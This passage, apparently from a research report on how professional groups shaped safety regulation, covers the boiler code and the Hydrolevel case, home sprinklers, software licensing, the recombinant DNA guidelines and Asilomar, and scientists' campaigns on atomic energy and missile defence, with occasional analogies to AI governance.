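The boiler code's success in changing the law is well documented. It also very likely saved lives, because it banned weak designs that inspectors could not have made safe, but its share of the 95% is unknown. States adopted the code in different years, so a researcher could estimate its effect by comparing explosions per boiler in early and late adopters, allowing for insurance.

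### The Hydrolevel case

ASME's volunteers often worked for companies that the code affected. Hydrolevel, which sold a safety device for boilers, won a customer from a larger competitor, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, and their company then wrote to ASME asking whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's met the code.

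ASME referred the letter to the same chairman. He prepared an "unofficial response" that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. It went out on ASME stationery, signed by an ASME employee, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers remained wary even after the committee replied.

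In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because the men behind the scheme had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The Court reasoned that an association could otherwise escape liability by taking care not to know what its committees were doing.

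The lesson of 1911 was that members who work in an industry bring expertise and make a code easier for the industry to accept. Hydrolevel shows that such members can also use the code against a competitor. Legal adoption makes this more damaging, because customers cannot safely ignore an adverse ruling. An association that writes binding rules therefore has to police its own committees. The Court examined only one incident, so the case does not show that such abuse was common.

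### Home sprinklers

States adopt codes for houses in much the same way as boiler codes. The International Code Council, whose members are building and fire officials and others in construction, publishes a model residential code that states and cities can adopt whole or with changes. Its 2009 edition required automatic sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses. Fire officials had campaigned for the requirement because a sprinkler can control a fire before firefighters arrive.

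Home builders had opposed the requirement inside the Council and lost. They then argued to state governments that sprinklers would make new houses more expensive and that smoke alarms already protected occupants. Many states deleted the requirement or barred cities from imposing it. California and Maryland were among the few that kept it.

The fire officials had a specific remedy already written as a code, along with access, reasonable unity and the job of enforcing whatever the states adopted. The main difference from the boiler code was the opposition. A uniform boiler code gave manufacturers a simpler national market, but sprinklers added to most builders' costs without a comparable benefit. Builders could also ask each legislature to delete only the sprinkler requirement, which is easier than defeating a whole code.

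The sprinkler campaign also had no single disaster like Brockton to point to. House fires kill far more Americans than boilers do, but usually one or a few at a time, in places most legislators never hear about. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter's view that the shock of individual disasters moved legislators more than total losses did. The sprinkler dispute is consistent with that view, but the builders' opposition explains it equally well, and one dispute is not enough to separate the two explanations.

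### Licensing software engineers

Under the 1852 Act, engineers on passenger steamers needed a licence, and anyone who employed an unlicensed one faced a $100 fine. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. Supporters hoped that licensing would make someone accountable for software that could injure people, as a licensed civil engineer is for a bridge.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing, opposed the licensing of software engineers in 1999. It thought licensing was premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. An examiner can ask a civil engineer to calculate the load on a beam, but software engineers had no comparable agreement on which methods produce safe programs. A licence might therefore have reassured the public without protecting it. Some computer scientists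 had raised a related doubt in the 1980s, arguing that nobody could make missile-defence software trustworthy.

Another large association, the IEEE Computer Society, was more favourable to treating software as a branch of engineering, so legislators heard differing views from the profession. A national licensing exam still began in 2013, but the council of state licensing boards that ran it dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

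ACM had argued for roughly this outcome, but its opposition probably explains little of it. Most states let employees of industrial companies practise engineering without a licence, and most programmers are employees. They had little reason to sit an exam that their employers did not require, and employers had little reason to require it. The law made steamboat owners in 1853 hire licensed engineers, but software companies in 2013 could ignore the licence, as companies that develop AI can today.

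Licensing could have shut many ACM members out of their own field. They had trained in mathematics or computer science, and the usual route to an engineering licence included an exam on general engineering subjects they had never studied. This gave ACM a reason to oppose licensing, although sociologists who regard licensing as a way for an occupation to raise its income would have expected ACM to support it. ACM's technical objections were reasonable, but they also suited its members, so this case doesn't show whether principle or interest mattered more.

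## Biologists: the recombinant DNA pause and the federal bills that failed

Biologists persuaded the federal government to adopt safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1976, and a year later they helped stop Congress from passing a law on the subject. To make recombinant DNA, a biologist joins a piece of DNA from one organism to a carrier that can copy itself inside a cell, such as a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA. A host cell, usually a bacterium, takes up the combined molecule and copies it as the cell multiplies.

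The recombinant DNA pause is the famous part of this story. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) presents it to AI policy researchers as a case where collaboration worked, and AI researchers who call for a pause also cite it.

### From a letter to a set of rules

The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium with many strains living in the human gut. In June 1973, biologists at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings, worried that someone might accidentally make a harmless strain dangerous. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, as Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a history prepared for Congress. The academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford.

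In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

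About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gave the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions would start strict and change as biologists learned more. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, seemed too risky for any laboratory then available.

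The estimates were largely guesses. *Trust in Science* explains that nobody could study the danger without working with microbes, which can escape and multiply.

In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, recalled that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were becoming less effective at restraining scientists. He issued the guidelines that June, and they were stricter than what the scientists at Asilomar had recommended.

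### Matching containment to risk

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a system that combined two kinds of barrier. One, physical containment, ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility designed for maximum containment. P3 laboratories kept their air pressure lower than the rest of the building's so that air flowed in, not out.

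Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which does not usually settle in the gut. For EK2, biologists had to cripple the strain or the carrier of the foreign DNA until no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could maintain that DNA in ordinary surroundings. EK3 set the same standard but required tests in animals to confirm it.

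The table shows what the guidelines required for "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist clones a mixture of all an organism's DNA fragments without knowing what each one does.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
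| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Primates came last because their tissue was most likely to contain viruses that infect people. A biologist who purified a fragment to 99% and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes could drop one level on either scale. A purified bird gene therefore needed P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1.

Two barriers protect far better than one if they fail independently. If one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and one in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA outside, only about one in 100 trillion would do both. But a large spill bypasses the first barrier. Ten litres of culture can hold some ten trillion bacteria, and if all of it spilled, about 100,000 of them would get past the second barrier. The guidelines normally limited cultures of bacteria known to make harmful products to ten litres.

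### Whom the rules bound

The guidelines were a condition of NIH's grants and contracts, not a law, and NIH could punish a violation by withholding money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorization. NIH penalized him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

By January 1977, other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had adopted the same guidelines for the research they funded. The guidelines then covered most of the field, because the government paid for most of the research. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore them, although Johnson reports that most chose to follow them.

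### The inquiry in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Several had ties to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who wanted the public to take part in such decisions. A newspaper story alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with Harvard for years.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci shifted the debate from how to run a laboratory safely, which the scientists at Asilomar had discussed, to public health. Vellucci asked what would go into the sewers and why anyone would put this laboratory in one of the most crowded cities in the country. Massachusetts cities already had broad legal powers over public health.

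The city council imposed a moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some extra restrictions. The council then passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory in the city, banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees.

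The ban on P4 had a larger effect than Time's *Doomsday* suggested when it called these standards only slightly stricter than NIH's. Shotgun experiments with DNA from adult primates needed either P4 or EK3 bacteria, and NIH had not certified any EK3 bacteria, so for the time being nobody could legally do them in Cambridge. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of Asilomar's organizers, complained to his provost that the city forbade work that NIH allowed.

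### How the federal bills failed

At first many biologists wanted a federal law, because it could protect them from local restrictions in cities like Cambridge. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, an August 1977 news report by Fields, describes researchers urging Congress that spring to set uniform national rules. By Fredrickson's count, members introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA during the 1977–78 Congress.

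The most important bill was S. 1217, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in April and then rewrote. It would have set up a national commission to license laboratories. Six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists, and its staff would have included 50 inspectors. The bill would also have reserved a third of the seats on each local safety committee for non-biologists with no connection to the institution.

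Harlyn Halvorson, the immediate past president of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), helped lead the opposition. He called it "an amazing coalition" of more than two dozen scientific groups, including the Genetics Society of America and the Association of American Medical Colleges. Halvorson objected to the bill's cost and bureaucracy, and said it would "delegate too much authority to lay people". He also argued that four years of experiments had produced no bacteria more dangerous than the originals.

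The coalition was open to some legislation. Halvorson thought a House bill met most of the coalition's principles because it left authority with NIH's parent department and with local committees on which researchers would be well represented.

Scientists from several groups met Kennedy but won few changes, so the bill's opponents tried to delay a vote. "We hope they won't take the bill up so it can fester awhile," one university lobbyist told Fields. By October Kennedy had withdrawn support from his own bill, and the Senate never debated it. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed Kennedy's withdrawal to the scientists' campaign.

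In 1978 two House Democrats, Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers, proposed a simpler bill that would have applied NIH's safety standards to everyone for two years. Fredrickson endorsed it. Universities lobbied for a strong clause overriding local rules, which environmental groups lobbied against. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard had already dropped its support for an earlier version after an amendment softened the language on federal standards. The 1978 bill cleared committee but never reached the floor.

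### Whether the scientists caused the failure

A professional association and its allies fairly clearly blocked Kennedy's bill. Most bills fail anyway, but this one had passed committee, and Kennedy abandoned it after scientists campaigned against it. Fredrickson, who wanted national standards, also linked the scientists' appeals to the legislators' loss of interest.

*The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's staff paper on the 1978 bill, gives a different explanation. It blames the many amendments about procedure and suggests that the 1977 bills had stalled simply through inertia. Zimmerman was promoting a replacement and had some reason to play down the opposition. The two explanations are compatible, since a complicated bill is easier to delay.

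The evidence is weaker for the 1978 bill, which was close to what ASM had said it could accept. The dispute over local rules and a growing belief that the danger was small probably hurt the bill more.

Biologists had good access and could offer Congress an alternative to the bills, because NIH's rules already covered most of the research. They were less united than the coalition's size suggests. Biologist Ursula Goodenough told the Crimson that she had left the debate because "all of us were feeling very pressured", and the newspaper reported that junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers by objecting to senior colleagues' research.

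### The rules loosen

NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, exempting many experiments and lowering the containment required for others. It lowered containment again for some work with *E. coli* K-12 in January 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. About 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary and removing every penalty for breaking them. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, though in a much weaker form.

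### Self-restraint or self-protection

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, defends the scientists in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that they raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt and that their caution was reasonable given what they knew in 1975. He estimates that this caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, argued that the organizers of Asilomar narrowed the question to laboratory accidents, which biologists could claim to manage, and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. She attributes the fall largely to pressure from scientists and industry, and doubts that new evidence of safety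 was the main reason.

The events of 1974 fit Walters's account better. If biologists had only wanted to keep outsiders away, they should have kept quiet, since few outsiders had noticed the risk. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and campaigned against any legislation.

The events of 1977 fit the critics' account better. According to Zimmerman, nobody in the debate disputed that the safety standards should be NIH's. The dispute was over who would administer them, which made it a contest over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. Halvorson's coalition wanted biologists to keep most of that power.

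The loosening is harder to interpret. Specialists in infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had barely consulted before 1976, thought it very unlikely that K-12 could cause an epidemic. Other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. But commercial interest was growing. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms in 1980. Both accounts are consistent with looser rules in those years, so the timing does not show which is right.

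Outsiders gained some influence. In December 1978 the government added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In 1996 ASM opposed a plan by NIH's director to abolish the committee, which is hard to explain if biologists simply wanted to be rid of oversight. But by then the committee mostly reviewed gene therapy, so keeping it placed no burden on most microbiologists.

Events in Cambridge suggest that Halvorson's fears about lay control were exaggerated. The ordinance at first forced some Harvard biologists to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. But when the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge and helped the city revise its rules for industrial work. An executive noted that the battle there had already been fought, while neighbouring cities remained uncertain. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*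 (2025) says that Biogen chose Cambridge "precisely because" its rules were consistent and enforceable. That overstates the role of the rules, since company documents that Scheffler quotes describe being near MIT or Harvard as "of key importance". Still, some ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules by 2024, and the area has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

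### Heritable genome editing

Baltimore and Berg joined another appeal in March 2015. A tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place, and biologists could now try to edit a human embryo so that the resulting child would pass the change on. Writing in *Science* with 16 others, they strongly discouraged any attempt to do this in patients. An international summit that December said such attempts would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

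In the same month, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials with edited embryos. The scientists may have contributed to the ban, but legislators who opposed embryo research had their own reasons for it.

The appeals did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The NIH guidelines had worked largely because biologists needed NIH's money, but He's work required only a fertility clinic and willing couples. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years in 2019. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021, so the stricter law followed a scandal rather than a warning, as it had with steamboats.

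The American ban is a clause in an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2025 two professional associations and a trade association in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year at least two American start-ups said they planned to study embryo editing.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to make one and funders not to pay for the work.

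This appeal has some advantages over the one in 2015. The scientists who made it thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and some had given up their own plans to create them. No company yet depended on making them. The request is also specific enough for a funder to adopt as written. By the end of 2025 it had led to conferences and statements of support but, apparently, not to binding national laws. In 2026 it still seems to depend mainly on voluntary restraint.

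### Asilomar fifty years later

Scientists, scholars and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for an anniversary meeting. They discussed pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells (including mirror life), the release of engineered organisms, and how people talk about the future of biotechnology. In a statement published during the event, civil society groups challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and said that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

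The first meeting ended in one common position, but at this one participants drafted separate statements called "entreaties". The organizers published the 27 that at least 30 participants agreed to sign or endorse, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. No committee was in place to turn the entreaties into rules, whereas in 1975 NIH already had one for the conference's conclusions, and it met as soon as the conference ended.

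## Physicists and computer scientists: atomic energy law and missile defence

Between 1944 and 1950, scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to influence what governments did with it. They helped put American atomic energy under civilian control, but they could not prevent the bombing of Japan, an arms race with the Soviet Union or the hydrogen bomb. Many of them took part in several of these efforts, so their prestige and expertise cannot explain why the results differed.

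### Secret advice during the war

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had the best access to political leaders. In 1944 he met both Roosevelt and Churchill and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race. According to an account by the analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, which Langosco (2022) quotes in *Linkpost*, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed, but the next month he and Churchill resolved to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched.

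In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would make an arms race inevitable. The Franck report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first. According to von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, the Secretary of War's committee asked four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing cities. They replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to do so. Von Hippel, himself a physicist, objects that the question left out the Franck group's main concern, which was what Soviet leaders would conclude from the attack.

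Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, organized a petition to President Truman against using the bomb on Japan. Nearly 70 scientists signed it, but it probably never reached him. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, later looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard.

Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) note in *Once More Into the Breach* that all these efforts were secret and all failed. Secrecy kept the scientists from seeking allies, but publicity might not have made the efforts succeed. In polls taken just after Hiroshima, more than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing.

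### The May-Johnson bill

After the war, Congress had to decide who would run nuclear research. The War Department drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. Younger scientists feared that it would put even academic research under military secrecy. The senior physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly.

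Groups of younger scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and MIT sent representatives to Washington. Within a month they had a small office run by volunteers and had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, a campaign group of professionals. Von Hippel recalls that legislators and journalists were eager to meet them. By the end of the year the bill had stalled, and Senator Brien McMahon had introduced an alternative. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave control to a commission of five civilians.

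The bill's sponsors had expected it to pass quickly, so the scientists deserve much of the credit for the delay. Their contribution to the new law is harder to judge, because Truman and many senators had their own reasons for wanting civilian control.

The law was also a limited victory for the scientists. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, with penalties up to death for some disclosures, and the civilian commission went on to build thousands of bombs. Von Hippel adds that the scientists quickly lost influence as public interest faded and they returned to their laboratories.

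This case is evidence against the idea that a profession must be united to change policy, since its most famous members were on the other side. It also offers little support for the idea that scientists must be disinterested to succeed, because the younger scientists wanted freedom for their own research. They did have legislators who wanted guidance, and they were trying to stop a bill, which is easier than passing one.

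### International control and the hydrogen bomb

Scientists had more influence over the American proposal for international control than its failure suggests. In early 1946 Oppenheimer was the leading scientist on a State Department advisory panel, which proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Much of the scientists' idea had become American policy by that June, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations.

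The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews later explanations, including Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, and Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. This suspicion was reasonable, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Sebenius's point about bargaining applies here, because experts had changed Washington's view of its interests without giving Moscow enough reason to accept the deal.

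In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the commission's scientific advisers met to consider the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present, including Oppenheimer, who chaired the meeting, opposed a rush to build it. Three of the five commissioners also opposed it. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for the weapon, as did military leaders and members of Congress. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to proceed.

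Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, both prominent opponents of the hydrogen bomb, later worked on it. Even if they had refused, the government could have turned to Edward Teller and others, although the work might have taken longer.

| Episode | Who had to agree | Public debate | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck report and petition, 1945 | Truman and his advisers | None | The wish to end the war quickly | Rejected |
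| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Congress and Truman | Extensive | War Department | Adopted |
| International control, 1946 | American and Soviet governments | Extensive | Mutual distrust | Rejected by the Soviet Union |
| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Truman | Little before the decision | Fear of a Soviet lead | Rejected |

Public debate may have helped in 1945, but it was not enough to secure international control. Civilian control was also the only one of these requests that did not appear to require giving up an advantage over an enemy. Four cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

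### Decoys and the cost of interceptors

Physicists could argue on technical grounds that missile defence would not work, an argument they had lacked against the hydrogen bomb.

A long-range missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, where no air slows light objects. A balloon released with the warhead therefore travels alongside it, and the attacker can put the warhead inside a second balloon so that the two look alike. A defender who cannot tell them apart has to shoot at both. Air strips away light decoys as they fall, but by then the defender has very little time and can protect only a small area. The attacker can also explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to blind the defender's radar.

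Suppose, with invented figures, that a warhead and nine good decoys cost the attacker $10 million. The defender fires two interceptors at each object, at $4 million apiece, spending $80 million. If the defender could pick out the warhead, two interceptors would be enough, and the defence would cost $8 million, less than the attack. The argument about decoys therefore depends on whether the defender can tell them from warheads. Even if the defender can, the attacker may be able to add warheads more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors and radars.

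The physicist Herbert York told Congress in 1963 that offensive missiles would always have the advantage, according to Physics World. His argument is weaker for missile silos than for cities. Silos can survive nearby explosions, so defenders can wait to intercept warheads until the decoys have fallen behind, and a country can retaliate even if only some of its missiles survive.

### From Sentinel to the 1969 Senate vote

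In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy a missile defence called Sentinel, although his science advisers had argued that an enemy could easily defeat it. Officials could ignore this advice because it was confidential. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) describe officials publicly misrepresenting confidential advice about Sentinel and its successor.

Two government advisers, Bethe and Richard Garwin, took the argument to the public in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The Army planned to put 13 of Sentinel's 17 interceptor sites near major cities, as Gronlund (2023) recounts in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Suburban residents nearby had a more immediate objection than the physicists did. They feared an accident with the long-range interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

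Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago gave local activists fact sheets and talks, so defence officials who came to explain Sentinel met an angry and well-informed audience. The scientists did not have to create this opposition, which did not depend on residents caring about the arms race.

Gronlund writes that this opposition led to Sentinel's cancellation in March 1969, but the cancellation was partial. President Nixon dropped the urban sites, moved much of the system to missile fields and renamed it Safeguard. The residents had largely got what they wanted, but the scientists now had to argue against a defence of missile silos, where their technical case was weaker.

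The Senate Foreign Relations Committee invited scientific critics to testify alongside defence officials. In July, Garwin sent every senator a three-page letter on Safeguard's cost and effectiveness. On August 6 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, which would have failed on the tie even without Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote against it. Such a close vote on a major weapon was a large change from the usual Cold War deference to the Pentagon, though anger over Vietnam had also made senators more willing to challenge it.

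Scientists disagreed about Safeguard. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported it, complained to a professional association, the Operations Research Society of America, about calculations that opponents had presented to the Senate. In 1971, long after the vote, the society published a report that largely supported his complaint. The report started a quarrel over whether an association should judge its members' political testimony.

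In January 2026 the historian Benjamin Wilson accused Bethe and Garwin of privately helping the missile defence programmes that they criticized in public. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, replies that Garwin openly told senators in his letter that he had contributed to the concepts behind Safeguard. Bernstein also cites a 1965 report in which government advisers warned that deployment might be to the "long-term net disadvantage" of the United States. The letter is strong evidence that Garwin was not hiding his work. Historians cannot easily settle the question about Bethe, because the government has closed his papers to researchers. In any case, Bethe and Garwin's work on weapons made it hard for officials to dismiss them as uninformed.

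### Who wanted the 1972 treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each superpower to one site with 100 interceptors. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months. The treaty did far more to limit defences than to limit the arms race, since both countries were building towards about 10,000 long-range warheads.

Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that an American epistemic community created the shared understanding that nuclear arms control was based on. Its members, including scientists and strategists, developed the theory that missile defences could make war more likely by leading the other side to build more missiles or fear a first strike. Some took government posts, while others explained the theory to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from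 both blocs, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group.

The change in the Soviet position supports this account. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on defences when Johnson proposed them in June 1967, but his government accepted them five years later. Von Hippel reports that Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet scientist, credited the informal discussions in a report he drafted shortly before his death in 1972. Millionshchikov was writing close to the events, but he had helped organize the discussions and had reason to think well of them.

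Cost and strategy could also explain the change. In 1967 the Soviet Union had interceptors around Moscow and the United States had none. By 1972 the Americans were building a more advanced system, Safeguard, which Soviet leaders could stop only by accepting limits on theirs. Nixon could see that Congress might stop funding Safeguard, so he gave up little by trading it away. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because its supporters made it serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Politicians could therefore support it without accepting the experts' theory.

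The economist Thomas Schelling was one of the main theorists of arms control, and the historian Cameron writes that the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's vision well. Adler's claim requires such a fit, but the fit does not prove it, because the agreements also served the interests of both governments. The experts' influence probably explains why the treaty restricted defences, which few people had thought dangerous in the 1950s. Bargaining and the near-defeat in the Senate better explain why the governments signed when they did. Adler is persuasive about where the idea came from, but less so if the claim is that governments would have rejected such a treaty had cost been the only argument for it.

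### Software for a shield in space

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would study lasers and interceptors, many of them in space. Physicists repeated their arguments about countermeasures, and computer scientists added one of their own.

David Parnas, an expert on software engineering who had long advised the US Navy, joined a Pentagon panel on SDI's computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He gave up a fee of $1,000 a day, and he did not object to military work in general, so it was hard to attribute his objections to self-interest or pacifism. His argument had several steps:

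- Programmers would have to specify how to recognize targets and decoys that the enemy designed and could change.
- A bridge that holds ten tons will usually hold nine, but one wrong instruction can make a program fail on an input very close to one it handled correctly. Testing a sample of cases therefore gives much less assurance.
- Nobody could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war.
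- Large programs become dependable after users find errors and programmers fix them, but this war might last less than an hour.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the system, even if by luck it worked. Supporters claimed that three layers of defence, each stopping 90% of warheads, would let through only one in a thousand, or ten out of 10,000. He replied that nobody had a basis for the 90% figure and that the layers would not fail independently. An error in shared software, for example, could disable all three.

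Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group founded in the early 1980s, publicized these arguments and helped organize debates. Supporters of SDI cited the telephone network as another huge system that usually worked, but engineers had corrected that network through years of daily use, and it was not under nuclear attack. The rest of Parnas's panel thought a decentralized design could make the software feasible, but criticized the Pentagon for leaving software until late in its planning.

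Whether Parnas was right depended on how well the system had to work. He was right about a shield that people could rely on to protect cities, because if even 1% of 10,000 warheads got through, there would be 100 nuclear explosions. His argument has less force against a defence meant only to make an attacker less confident, which could tolerate many more failures.

### The pledge and the physicists' report

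In 1985 the SDI office began offering grants to universities. Gronlund quotes the office as saying that it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that work by someone at MIT would help. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge to refuse SDI money. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed it, a number announced in a report that Gronlund co-wrote.

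The signers could not deprive the programme of labour, since companies and government laboratories could do most of the work. But the office had wanted universities involved partly for their reputation, and the pledge made that reputation harder to use. The signers therefore had more leverage than the pacifist scientists of the early 1950s, though their refusal put little pressure on anyone who already supported SDI.

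The American Physical Society, a professional association, took a more cautious route. Its study group included scientists from industry and the weapons laboratories and had access to secret information. In its report, published in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in July 1987, the group judged that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences. Gronlund says the report concluded that SDI was unworkable, but that overstates the finding. The report did not cover rocket interceptors or software. This narrow scope probably made it more credible, but also let the Pentagon reply that the first defences would not use lasers.

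### What changed in budgets and plans

Congress increased SDI's funding from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988, while the scientists were protesting, but it repeatedly provided less than Reagan requested. It also stopped the administration from carrying out tests that would have breached the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty. The scientists' doubts gave legislators an argument for both restrictions, but so did the budget deficit and the wish to preserve the treaty.

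SDI's plans shrank more than its budget did. The Pentagon was already emphasizing rocket interceptors over lasers for a first deployment before the physicists' report came out. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush replaced the goal of stopping a massive Soviet attack with protection against small ones. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 and shifted the emphasis to ground-based defences. Gronlund writes that expert opposition had damaged the programme politically. That may be so, but the dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991 would have weakened the case for SDI even without any protest.

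In April 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, published a study of the countermeasures an attacker could use to defeat Clinton's planned missile defence system. Five months later Clinton declined to deploy the system, citing countermeasures among other reasons. His successor withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and deployed interceptors anyway.

In *Why Does Missile Defense Still Enjoy Bipartisan Support in Congress?*, Ghoshroy blames SDI for giving contractors a large source of income and notes that the effort to defend the American mainland has lasted nearly six decades. In May 2025 President Trump announced another system, Golden Dome, at a stated cost of $175 billion. Scientists have helped delay and shrink missile defences several times, but they have not built a lasting majority against them.

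### Whether outsiders can steer

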